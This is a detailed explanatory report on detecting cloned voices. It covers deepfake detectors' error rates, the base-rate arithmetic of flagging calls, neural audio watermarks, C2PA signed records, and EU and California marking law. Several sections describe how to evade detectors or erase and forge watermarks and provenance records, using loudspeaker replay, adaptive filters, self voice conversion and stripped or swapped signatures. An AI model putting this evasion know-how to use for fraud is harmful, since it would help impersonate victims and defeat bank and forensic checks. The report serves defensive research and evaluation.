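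On ASVspoof 5, Neural Defend's detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.05% for uncompressed clips, 0.13% for clips compressed as on an older mobile phone network, and 0.35% in the worst case, where clips had passed through two kinds of compression. The phone compression was simulated. Modulate points out that the arena contains little phone-quality sound and doesn't test detectors on live audio.

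A more basic difficulty is that neural codecs, which cloning software uses to produce sound, can also compress genuine recordings. The ASVspoof 5 organisers count real speech that has passed through a neural codec as real, while CodecFake+, another test collection, includes such speech among its fakes. *AUDDT*, a toolkit for testing detectors, found that a widely used detector often flagged real speech as fake after a neural codec or speech enhancement software had processed it. False alarms are likely to become more common as phones and meeting apps adopt such software.

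### Replayed, edited and reposted recordings

Neural Defend's report provides the strongest evidence on the limits of current detectors, because the company published its failures as well as its successes. The table shows results for one detector at one threshold.

| Material | Fakes missed | Real speech flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| Recent clones, original files (EchoFake) | 0.16% | 0.06% |
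| The same kind of clones, replayed through a loudspeaker (EchoFake) | 42.4% | 0.63% |
| Social media clips in 14 languages (ML-ITW) | 21.2% | 4.3% |
| Real recordings with one synthetic word (PartialEdit, no codec) | 66% | not tested |

Replay matters for banks because a thief may hold a phone up to a loudspeaker, as the Zhejiang researchers and the BBC's Shari Vahl did in their tests. Playing and re-recording the sound adds room echo and removes some of the detail that a detector needs. Training a detector on replayed speech helps, but only to some extent. A detector trained on EchoFake's replayed clips had an EER of 0.27% in familiar conditions and 11.86% when the speakers, generators and replay conditions were new. Neural Defend's detector, which had no such training, did worse on the first test, at 10.83%, but better on the second, at 7.74%.

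Whether software can detect an edited recording depends largely on how much of the clip is synthetic. In the LlamaPartialSpoof dataset, a language model rewrote part of a sentence, and cloning software generated the new words in the original speaker's voice.

| Synthetic share of the clip | Fakes detected |
|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% |
| 50% or more | 95.1% |
| 25–50% | 65.2% |
| 10–25% | 26.7% |
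| Under 10% | 4.0% |

The detector gives one score to the whole file, so a long stretch of genuine speech outweighs a short fake. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because most of the missed fakes scored very low. The detector was evidently detecting the editing software's codec rather than the edit. It caught every one-word edit when the software had passed the entire file through the codec, but only about a third when the software had pasted the new word into the untouched original.

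Software that scores a recording piece by piece may do better on files in which only part of the speech is synthetic. In a dispute over what someone said, this kind of forgery matters most, because one changed word may be enough. This is one reason to be careful with a detector's result in court.

Clips from social media combine several of these difficulties, including music, repeated compression and unknown generators. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated online in 2024, the best of eight commercial audio detectors was right 89% of the time, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. In 2026, Neural Defend reported 91% accuracy on ML-ITW. The overall figure includes many real clips, and the detector caught 97% of Spanish fakes but only 57% of Portuguese ones. The two collections are different, so these figures can't measure progress, but both are well below the 99.9%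 that Neural Defend reports on ASVspoof 5.

### Attackers who adapt

The tests described so far use fakes that already exist, but a thief can keep changing a fake until it passes. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner adapted fakes to get past both verification and detection in an earlier generation of systems. They succeeded up to 99% of the time within six attempts.

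The ASVspoof 5 competition included some fakes with filters designed to mislead detectors or verification systems. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of the competition, found that such attacks made the 53 teams' detectors less accurate. Neural Defend's newer detector caught at least 99.9% of the filtered fakes. But the filters' designers couldn't test them against that detector, and Selvarajan and colleagues say their tests don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to it.

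A vendor can respond by retraining its detector, but Hong and colleagues note that new cloning systems appear monthly while retraining can take months or years. It also helps to limit the number of attempts and not tell rejected callers which check failed. Neither measure prevents a thief from practising on a similar detector elsewhere.

### What the error rates mean on a phone line

Suppose a bank receives a million calls and 100 of them are clones. Its detector misses 1% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers. It will catch 99 clones, but it will also flag about 10,000 customers, because 1% of 999,900 is 9,999. The chance that a flagged call is really a clone is

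clones caught / (clones caught + genuine calls flagged) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The same calculation with other error rates shows how much depends on false alarms.

| Error rates | Clones caught | Genuine calls flagged | Flagged calls that are clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% both ways | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.14% both ways, Neural Defend's EER on ASVspoof 5 | 100 | 1,400 | 1 in 15 |
| 1.4% missed and 2.5% flagged, Resemble AI in the early Podonos round | 99 | 24,998 | 1 in 255 |
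| 21.2% missed and 4.3% flagged, Neural Defend on social media clips | 79 | about 42,600 | 1 in 541 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.14% barely changes the number of clones caught, but it saves about 8,600 customers from being wrongly flagged. If an employee needed five minutes to check each flagged call, the work would fall from about 840 hours to 125.

Laboratory tests usually contain a much higher proportion of fakes than calls to a bank would. The main error measure in ASVspoof 5 is based on the assumption that 5% of clips are fake. At that rate, a million calls would include 50,000 clones, and if a detector misclassified 1% of clones and 1% of real voices, about five out of six calls it flagged would be clones. A threshold chosen for those conditions would flag too many genuine callers if only one call in 10,000 were a clone.

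A threshold also works only if scores mean the same thing outside the laboratory. Wang, Delgado and colleagues asked competing teams for scores interpretable as log-likelihood ratios, and set a threshold of about −0.64 from the assumed seriousness of each kind of error and the assumed share of fakes. The team with the lowest EER submitted scores between 0 and 1, all above the threshold, so its detector would have accepted every fake. A team can fix this by rescaling its scores, but it needs recordings that resemble the calls it will receive.

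A bank can raise the share of alarms that are correct by running the detector only on the types of calls where clones are more likely. Suppose 10,000 of its million calls ask to pay a new recipient, and 50 of the 100 clones are among them. With a 1% error rate, the detector would flag about 100 genuine callers and 49 or 50 clones. About one alarm in three would be correct, which could be enough to justify a call-back. The bank would miss the other 50 clones, which ask for something else, such as an account balance or a new password.

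## Can a watermark identify machine-made speech?

A watermark can identify machine-made speech if the software that generated the speech added a mark and nothing has since erased it. In laboratory tests, the detector designed for a watermark finds nearly all intact marks. However, neural codecs and voice conversion erase most of the marks researchers have tested, and a criminal can choose software that adds none. A mark is therefore good evidence that a machine made a recording, but a missing mark is very weak evidence that a human did.

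### How a neural watermark works

AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta released in 2024, became the standard example of a neural watermark. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe two neural networks that they trained together. The first, the embedder, takes in a recording and produces a very quiet sound of the same length. Adding the two gives the marked recording:

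marked speech = speech + watermark

The second network, the reader, estimates the probability that a mark is present at each of 16,000 points per second.

Training has to keep the mark inaudible to people but easy for the detector to find. A loud sound hides a quieter one at the same moment and in the same frequency range, so one penalty compares the loudness of the mark with that of the speech in each frequency band. Another penalty rises when the detector makes a mistake. The training software also damages the marked speech with filters, echo, noise or a change of speed before passing it to the detector, so the embedder learns to put the mark where such damage won't remove it.

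During training, the software also replaces random stretches of marked speech with the unmarked original, silence or another recording, so that the reader learns to find where a mark starts and stops. This could help with edited recordings, which detectors often miss when only a word or two is synthetic. If the editing software marked the words it generated, a reader could locate them.

AudioSeal's watermark has about one four-hundredth of the energy of the speech. In a listening test, people rated the quality of watermarked clips at 77 out of 100 and the originals at 80.

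A watermark can also carry a short message that identifies the audio's source. AudioSeal's message has 16 bits. The detector averages its estimate of each bit over the marked stretch, then picks the registered source whose message differs from the result in the fewest bits. San Roman and colleagues report almost perfect results when choosing among 1,000 models, even on edited audio.

### Matches by chance

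A reader that looks for a message will produce 16 bits even from unmarked speech. If each bit is as random as a coin toss, the chance that all 16 match a particular message is

(1/2)¹⁶ = 1/65,536

An exact match is strong evidence, but damage to a recording often flips a bit or two of the watermark. Accepting near matches would recover more damaged marks but also produce many more false matches.

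| Wrong bits allowed | Messages that count as a match | Chance of a false match | False matches in a million unmarked clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 65,536 | 15 |
| 1 | 17 | 1 in 3,855 | 259 |
| 2 | 137 | 1 in 478 | 2,090 |
| 3 | 697 | 1 in 94 | 10,635 |

These figures are for a single registered message. With 1,000 registered messages, a random 16-bit string would exactly match one of them 1.5% of the time. AudioSeal avoids this problem by checking whether a mark is present before it reads the message. Earlier watermark readers were trained without unmarked speech, and San Roman and colleagues warn that this can make their published detection rates too high.

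Even a low error rate is a problem on a large platform, for the same reason as on a bank's phone line. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that handles a billion clips a day. If its watermark reader wrongly flagged one clip in 1,000, employees would have to review a million clips every day.

### Ordinary damage

*A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested four free watermarking systems against 20 kinds of distortion, using speech, music and environmental sounds. Most of the team worked at Sony. The table shows how often each system recovered its whole message after some of the stronger distortions, which listeners could hear but found acceptable.

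| Distortion | AudioSeal | SilentCipher | Timbre | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 95% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| MP3 compression | 92% | 14% | 92% | 29% |
| Changed speed | 72% | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Room echo | 22% | 45% | 57% | 73% |
| Encodec (neural codec) | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Descript (neural codec) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After clips passed through the neural codec Encodec, AudioSeal's reader got 96% of the bits right. If errors fell at random, 52% of clips (0.96¹⁶) would have all 16 bits right. The actual figure was 65%, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the clips. AudioSeal probably did better than the others against Encodec because Meta's researchers based its networks on that codec. That did not help against Descript, a different neural codec.

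*SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), a review of audio watermarking, tested nine systems against a wider range of damage, with 22 kinds of distortion at 109 settings. No system survived them all. One common editing effect reduced all nine to little better than guessing while the audio still sounded good.

Playing a recording aloud and re-recording it can also remove its watermark, and the person doing this may not know the mark was there. When Wen and colleagues re-recorded marked audio through a laptop's loudspeaker and microphone, the marks from WavMark and Timbre survived at half a metre, but none of the nine systems' marks survived at five metres. The test used only five clips per system.

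### Why neural codecs erase marks

An audio codec saves space by discarding detail that listeners won't notice is gone. A watermark also has to be unnoticeable, so a good codec tends to remove it. Özer and colleagues argue that a perfect codec would remove even a perfect watermark.

Neural codecs damage watermarks more than MP3 does because they rebuild the sound from a compact code instead of storing an approximation of the original waveform. They preserve the words, pitch and character of the voice but generate the fine detail afresh. Training on this kind of damage helped only a little in the 2025 tests. When Özer and colleagues retrained AudioSeal with neural codecs among the distortions, its recovery rate rose from 65% to 79% after Encodec but stayed at zero after Descript.

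A watermark can be lost without an attack, because calls and online platforms increasingly pass speech through neural codecs and noise-removal software. Several teams have therefore tried to put the mark in the part of the sound that a codec keeps.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-MARK*, start from the lists of numbers that a codec uses to represent speech. They choose a secret direction v among those numbers and adjust the waveform slightly until the codec's representation z leans that way. The reader then runs the codec again and calculates

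score = average over all frames of z(t) · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, so a higher score indicates a stronger lean. A codec is likely to preserve this change because the change affects the numbers the codec uses to rebuild the sound.

After clips passed through the neural codec SNAC, the detector found Chen and colleagues' watermark in 80.8% of clips from one collection of read speech and 93.3% from another. For AudioSeal's watermark, the rates were 5% and 8.3%. Chen and colleagues had designed their watermark around a version of SNAC, which made this test easier. But nearly all the marks that survived it in read speech also survived three codec versions they had not used in the design.

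The method has several limitations. The mark carries no message, so it can't be used to identify the source. Embedding takes 150 rounds of adjustment per clip, so it suits files better than live calls. After a filter removed everything above 4 kHz, roughly as an old-fashioned phone line does, the mark was readable in 76% of clips from the first speech collection. The reader also wrongly detected marks in up to 9.2% of unmarked clips, depending on the collection. The rates for the two speech collections were 0% and 1.7%, but each had at most 120 clips, so a true rate of 2% could easily have produced no false detections.

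Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, returned to training on damaged audio and got much better results than Özer and colleagues had. They took Timbre's design and added a neural codec to the training distortions. This was enough to make the mark survive codecs, but it also made the mark too audible. To recover the sound quality, they trained the reader to give more weight to the most useful moments, so the mark no longer had to be equally strong everywhere, and they removed the mark from the 10% of places where it harmed the sound most. Repeating each bit of the message three times partly compensated for this removal.

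The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marks found with the share of positive results that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Processing | CRAW | Best rival | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACodec (used in CRAW's training) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| EnCodec | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| TiCodec | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Noise removal, hardest case | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Chernin and Fetaya set every system to flag 1% of unmarked clips. If the test had equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips, CRAW's lowest score, 0.83, means it detected the watermark in about 71% of the marked clips.

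A 1% false-alarm rate matters if someone wants to use the mark as evidence, and CRAW's detector would have about that rate at the tested setting. CRAW's message has only 10 bits, so an exact match occurs by chance once in 1,024 clips, and a match with up to one wrong bit occurs about once in 93. CRAW's mark also has about nine times the energy of Timbre's, although a standard measure of perceived quality rated the two almost the same. Embedding takes 171 milliseconds per clip, compared with 21 without the step that removes the most harmful parts of the mark.

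Other groups are taking similar approaches. *NeuMark* (2026) describes a system that spreads a 16-bit message across a codec's own codes. The marks in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) faded more gradually than AudioSeal's under repeated compression and also survived a codec the researchers had not used in the design.

### Voice conversion

Voice conversion is a harder test for a watermark than compression. *Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking* (Özer, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which software converts a person's voice into that same person's voice. The software separates what the speaker said from how the speaker sounds, then generates new speech from the two. The watermark belongs to neither part, so it disappears. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the watermarking system.

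The researchers tried this on five systems with two voice conversion programs. A bit error rate of 50% means that the reader is guessing.

| System | Errors before conversion | Errors after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Older signal-processing method | 14.8% | 49.0–49.6% |
| AudioSeal | 0% | 49.8–49.9% |
| Timbre | 0% | 49.0–50.2% |
| WMCodec | 0% | 50.1–53.9% |
| VoiceMark | 1.5% | 49.6–49.8% |

VoiceMark was designed to survive voice cloning. The converted speech was about as intelligible as the original, and its voiceprints had an average similarity of 0.86 or 0.75 to the real speaker's, depending on the program. Two real recordings of one person typically score no higher, so speaker verification would probably still accept many of the converted clips.

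Wen and colleagues had found the same weakness in seven systems, using five voice conversion programs. Neither study included Latent-Mark or CRAW, and the tests of those two did not include voice conversion. CRAW builds on Timbre, whose mark did not survive conversion, so CRAW's success against codecs does not guarantee that its mark would survive conversion. A detector may still catch converted speech, because conversion is itself a form of synthesis.

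Wen and colleagues also tested whether people could protect themselves by marking their recordings before publishing them. When they trained text-to-speech software on recordings with Timbre's mark, the clones carried the mark with almost every bit intact. But when the software copied a voice from a single reference clip without further training, the mark was lost. Most cheap cloning now works from a short clip, so this method protects against a smaller share of clones than it would have a few years ago.

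A company can't repair a weak watermark in recordings it has already released. It can improve the next version of its software, but anyone who learns how to erase the old mark can erase it from every existing file.

### Forged marks

A watermark proves where speech came from only if outsiders can't add it. In *Yours or Mine?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues replaced AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark watermarks with their own in nearly 100% of attempts. They counted an attempt as successful if the decoder no longer recovered the exact original message, so changing a single bit was enough. The attacks worked even without access to the original embedder.

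Older watermarking methods often used a secret key to decide where to hide the mark. Most neural systems have no such key and depend on keeping the network secret. Yao and colleagues point out that this is poor security, particularly when developers publish their networks for download.

A forger could add a watermark to a genuine recording to make it look synthetic. A politician caught on tape could circulate a watermarked copy and claim that the recording was machine-made. An earlier copy without the watermark would help expose the trick, but only if somebody had kept one and could show when they had received it.

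### When a detector learns the mark

Watermarks can also cause errors in detectors that were not designed to look for them. If only the synthetic examples in a detector's training data carry a watermark, the detector can learn to recognise the watermark instead of signs of synthesis.

Müller and Debus (2026) tested this in *The Watermark Shortcut* by training two copies of AASIST, the detector design described earlier. They trained one on ordinary recordings and the other on the same recordings with a watermark called PerTh added to all the fakes. The table shows their equal error rates (EERs).

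| Test recordings | Ordinary training | Training with marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fakes marked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Nothing marked | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Everything marked | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| Only the real speech marked | 16.4% | 74.6% |

The second detector looked excellent when the fakes were marked. Without the marks, it missed 80% of them, compared with 37% for the ordinary detector. When Müller and Debus marked real speech, the second detector classified 58% of it as fake, while the ordinary detector classified only 0.3% as fake. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern.

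The problem also affected a commercial detector, though less severely. Müller and Debus sent it 100 real English recordings, and it flagged 4% of them. After they added PerTh to the recordings, it flagged 13%. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of PerTh-marked speech. The size of the increase is uncertain with only 100 clips, but the training data makes chance an unlikely cause.

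The commercial detector still caught nearly all the fakes after the watermark was removed, so it had evidently learned to recognise synthesis as well as the watermark. This suggests that leading detectors' high scores don't come mainly from watermarks. But anyone building a benchmark with commercial cloning services should still check whether watermarks affect the results, since some of those services mark their output.

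Developers can fix the problem by training detectors on marked and unmarked copies of both real and synthetic speech. In Müller and Debus's experiment, this brought the EER on unmarked recordings back to 14.4%, and adding a mark to real speech changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells a detector and created PerTh, so he was reporting a side effect of his own employer's watermark.

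### What a missing mark means

A likelihood ratio shows why finding a mark and finding none are such unequal evidence. Suppose 30% of the cloned recordings that end up in disputes still have a readable mark (an invented figure), while a genuine recording matches by chance once in 65,536. Finding a mark gives a ratio of

0.30 / (1/65,536) ≈ 20,000

A mark is then about 20,000 times more probable if the recording is a clone than if it is genuine. Finding no mark gives

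0.70 / (65,535/65,536) ≈ 0.7

The absence of a mark therefore only slightly lowers the probability that a recording is a clone. Forgery weakens the positive result too. If someone had put a false mark on one in 1,000 of the genuine recordings, the first ratio would fall from about 20,000 to about 300.

If watermarks were more widely used, a missing mark would be stronger evidence that a recording isn't synthetic. It would help less in fraud cases, because criminals can choose which software to use. Users can often turn off the watermark in an open model, which anyone can download and run. Müller and Debus turned it off, for legitimate reasons, in the open text-to-speech systems they studied.

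A genuine mark doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong, either. It would also appear in an audiobook made with the narrator's consent.

### Which companies mark speech and check consent?

Several large developers watermark the speech their models generate. Müller and Debus report that Resemble AI puts the PerTh watermark in every clip from Chatterbox, its free text-to-speech model. They also list ElevenLabs among the commercial platforms that use watermarks. Meta has used the AudioSeal watermark in public demonstrations. Google said in 2025 that it marks speech from its Gemini models with its own watermark, SynthID.

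No single tool detects every company's watermark, so someone who receives a suspicious voicemail would have to check for each company's mark separately. Not every company offers the public a way to do this.

A company can also try to prevent misuse by checking that the speaker has agreed to have their voice cloned. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published an assessment of six voice cloning products. Its researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. These four services had no technical check of the speaker's consent and relied on customers to declare that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps that made unauthorised cloning harder. The companies may have changed their checks since then.

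A criminal can easily tick a box to claim consent. The Turkish service Alania-2 makes voice owners read out a random sentence, which is a much better check. Consent checks have the same basic limit as watermarks, since they apply only to people who use the service of the company that runs them.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The method must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The Act exempts software that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input.

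Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. That grace period has now ended. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The extra four months applied only to marking by providers. Businesses that use AI to make deepfakes got no extension on their duty to label them, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that sets out steps for complying with both duties.

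The marking rule applies to companies outside the EU that put their systems on the EU market, and the Act's general exemption for free and open-source software does not cover Article 50. But regulators will find it hard to act against a person who downloads a model and removes the marking code at home. The words "technically feasible" also leave unclear how much damage a mark must survive. A provider could have cited the 2025 results to argue that marks could not yet survive neural codecs, but CRAW makes that argument harder to defend.

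California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems create. The disclosure must state the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. As far as is technically feasible, it must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Providers must offer a free tool for detecting the disclosure, which would help with the lack of public detectors. An amendment passed in 2025 moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

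A 16-bit watermark is too short to meet these requirements by itself. It has 65,536 possible values, so a service that produced a million clips a day would run out of unique identifiers in about an hour and a half. A provider would need either a longer message, which is harder to hide and preserve, or signed data attached to the file. With signed data, the provider could also use a watermark to help recover the data if someone strips it out.

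From 1 January 2027, the 2025 amendment also bars websites that offer generative AI models for download from knowingly providing ones that don't add the required disclosures. This should make cloning software that doesn't mark its output somewhat harder to find, but it won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

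## Can signed records prove where a recording came from?

A signed record can prove that a recording hasn't changed since a particular device, program or organisation signed it, but not that a human spoke or that the words are true. Few voice recordings have a signed record so far, and many that do will lose it when somebody shares the file.

Most current systems follow the C2PA standard, which is maintained by a coalition of the same name that Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. A signed record can hold a recording's full history, while a watermark usually holds only a few bits. But the record is stored alongside the sound in the file, so it is easier to remove than a watermark.

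### What a record contains

Suppose a journalist records an interview on a device that supports the C2PA standard and saves it as an MP3. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out how the device makes the signed record.

The device starts with a list of statements, which the specification calls assertions. They might include the recorder's model, the time, and a statement that the file is an original recording and not the output of an AI system.

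One of the statements links the record to the audio. The device runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing any part of the file produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same number.

The device then lists the hashes of all the statements in a short document and signs it with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Only this key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to a name, such as the recorder's manufacturer. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. An outside service can also add a signed time stamp.

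According to docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0*, the code of an open-source C2PA library, the finished record goes into the MP3 itself, in the block of data that music players read for the title and artist. A record can't contain a hash of itself, so the hash has to skip the part of the file that holds the record. The standard lets devices skip some other parts too.

If the journalist trims the interview in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new record of the cut and keeps the old one. If the program doesn't support C2PA, the old hash no longer matches the recording. Someone can sign the trimmed version afterwards in another program, but they are then vouching for a cut that no record describes.

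### What a checker concludes

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains the results that checking software shows users. The table combines these results with the specification's rules.

| State of the interview file | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, signer's certificate on the trust list | Trusted | The named signer signed this audio and these statements |
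| Unchanged, signer unknown | Valid, but not trusted | The record is intact, but anyone could have made it |
| One byte of the audio changed | Rejected | Someone changed the audio, or the record belongs to another file |
| One byte of a statement changed | Rejected | Someone changed the record |
| Record removed | No Content Credentials found | The recording may be genuine or fake |

Changing one inaudible byte changes the hash, just as removing a sentence does. The hash check therefore fails whether someone saves the interview again at a lower quality or splices in a false answer.

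An unknown signer is a greater risk to a careless listener. A fraudster who has cloned a chief executive's voice can make his own certificate and sign a record that names the executive as the speaker. The record would be intact, so a listener who saw only the word "valid" might believe it.

A "trusted" result shows that the holder of a key signed the file, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that the signature doesn't certify that the signed statements are true. The core standard also doesn't cover people's identities, though optional extensions do. A typical record of the interview would identify the recorder but not the person speaking.

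The value of a signed record depends on who signed it. If a broadcaster signs all its interviews, its signature on a recording shows that it stands behind that recording. Someone who cloned the presenter's voice couldn't produce the signature without the broadcaster's key.

### The loudspeaker problem

A thief could play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker next to a recorder that signs its recordings. The recorder would correctly record the time, the device and the sound in the room, and the signature would be valid, even though nobody had spoken.

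Better security inside the recorder makes it harder to inject a fake file, but it doesn't help against a fake played through a loudspeaker, because that sound enters through the microphone in the normal way. *Signing Right Away* (2025), which is about cameras, explains that signing software on an untrusted device can authenticate only the data it receives, not whether that data came from the sensor or from a file that an attacker fed in. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, conclude that cameras and recorders working offline need a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware, for their records to merit high confidence.

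In RedTech's *Proving what’s authentic for the human ear* (2026), Mounir Ibrahim and Visar Berisha argue that the problem is worse for sound than for pictures, because software can often spot a photograph of a screen but replayed audio has no similarly reliable cues. This is slightly overstated, since Neural Defend's detector caught 58% of replayed clones without special training. But a signing recorder that accepted the other 42% would give them genuine signatures.

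### Sensing the person who speaks

One way to deal with the loudspeaker is to measure the body of the person speaking as well as the sound. In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission awarded prizes in its Voice Cloning Challenge. ID Tech's *FTC Names Winners in Voice Deepfake Challenge* describes several approaches. OmniSpeech entered a detector. DeFake, by Ning Zhang, adds distortions to voice samples so that software can't clone them accurately. OriginStory, developed by Berisha and others at Arizona State University, tries to show that a human is speaking at the moment of recording.

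Berisha told NPR that people have a unique mechanism for producing speech, which a device can sense at the same time as the sound (*The government announced winners of a contest*, Michigan Public, 2024). The 2026 design puts a small radar sensor beside the microphone. While the microphone records, the radar picks up movements such as those of the lungs and vocal folds, and the software ties these signals to the audio. A loudspeaker has no lungs, and although a silent person sitting next to one would breathe, the movements shouldn't fit the words. The device could then store the result in a C2PA record or a watermark.

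It isn't clear how well this works, because Berisha and Ibrahim's article gives no error rates. Berisha runs the company that is developing OriginStory, and Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells C2PA software. The article also understates the accuracy of deepfake detection, a competing approach, putting it at roughly 65% on unfamiliar data. The best commercial detectors in 2026 were right about 99% of the time on several collections.

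Cost and availability matter too. In 2024 ID Tech described a system that would use the sensors already in people's devices. Its newer design needs an extra sensor, which the company hopes will be built into microphones, headsets, laptops and eventually phones.

Even a perfect sensor would show only that somebody spoke, so identifying the speaker would still require speaker verification. A thief might also speak quietly in front of the sensor while a loudspeaker plays his words converted into the victim's voice. His breathing and rhythm would match the sound except for a conversion delay of perhaps a tenth of a second. The software would have to detect that delay or the thief's own voice underneath. The check would also reject people who use a speech synthesiser because of illness.

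### Which devices and programs support audio?

The standard supports most audio file formats, including MP3, WAV and AIFF, and version 2.3 added Ogg Vorbis (C2PA, 2026). But far fewer products use it for recorded speech than for pictures.

Cameras were the first recording devices to adopt built-in signing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first consumer model, Leica's M11-P, to October 2023. Young and colleagues list newer models from Nikon and Canon, along with Google's Pixel 10 phone. According to its *Devices & hardware*, Truepic offers device makers a way to sign audio as well as images, but few dedicated voice recorders appear to have built-in signing.

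The Pixel 10 signs every photo taken with its own camera app, as Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. In May 2026 Google began extending this to video on the Pixel 8 and later models, according to 9to5Google. Filming a conversation may therefore be the easiest way to get a signed recording of it, since a signed video normally includes its soundtrack.

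Speech generators are further ahead than recorders in adopting signed records. In *Introducing Credentio*, Hanna (2026) reports that nearly 40 Google products use the company's C2PA code, which has handled tens of billions of generated files, including audio. According to its *C2PA content credentials in watermark detection* (2026), Resemble AI became an approved issuer in May 2026, so it can sign the voices it generates. These records help honest users label synthetic speech, but a fraudster can delete them.

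Adobe has built the C2PA standard into Creative Cloud, its set of editing programs. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests. SoundPatrol, which has a certified checker for recorded music, still speaks of moving audio provenance "from theory toward operational reality" (01net, *SoundPatrol Completes C2PA Validator Product Conformance*).

### What happens when people share the file

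*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that most ways of uploading a file remove its signed record, as does re-encoding. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials*, a company blog post, says social platforms routinely discard all the extra data in a file, including a photo's location and camera settings. It lists Facebook, Instagram, X and WhatsApp among the services that do this, and LinkedIn among those that keep records. The post also warns that this can vary by file type, so its list, which is based mainly on pictures, is weak evidence about voice recordings. A careful sender would first test the exact route the recording will take.

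A platform also has to read the record. In March 2026 the publication Indicator tested how platforms label AI-generated images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked the images with an older kind of metadata, which the other three apparently didn't check.

YouTube has shown a "Captured with a camera" label on some signed videos since 2024. The label covers both sound and picture, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep and display certain provenance data where technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new devices that record photos, audio or video must give Californian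 buyers the option of adding such data.

C2PA's main remedy for stripping is to keep a second copy of the record online. A watermark in the sound can hold a number that leads to the copy, as long as the watermark survives. Alternatively, software can calculate a fingerprint, a summary of the sound that stays roughly the same after compression, and search for a match, much as an app identifies a song. Young and colleagues favour linking records to watermarks. They consider fingerprints too unreliable for a confident automatic answer but useful to investigators. The hash in a recovered record still won't match a re-encoded file, but an investigator can learn from the record that a signed original exists, or once existed, for comparison.

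### Weaknesses in the signing system

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined attacks on the C2PA system itself and found that neither the specification nor the products built on it achieved C2PA's stated security goals. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the US National Security Agency.

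Their clearest example involves the Nikon Z6 III. Adam Horshack showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked its certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid. Another certified checker, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

C2PA made the online check for revoked certificates optional because asking a server about a certificate can reveal which file someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that checkers should instead download a list of revoked certificates, which would be safer and more private.

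They also replaced time stamps without detection. The time stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so an attacker can replace it. An honest time-stamping service gives the current time, so a replacement should only make a file look newer than it is. That could still matter in a dispute over whether somebody said something before or after a certain date.

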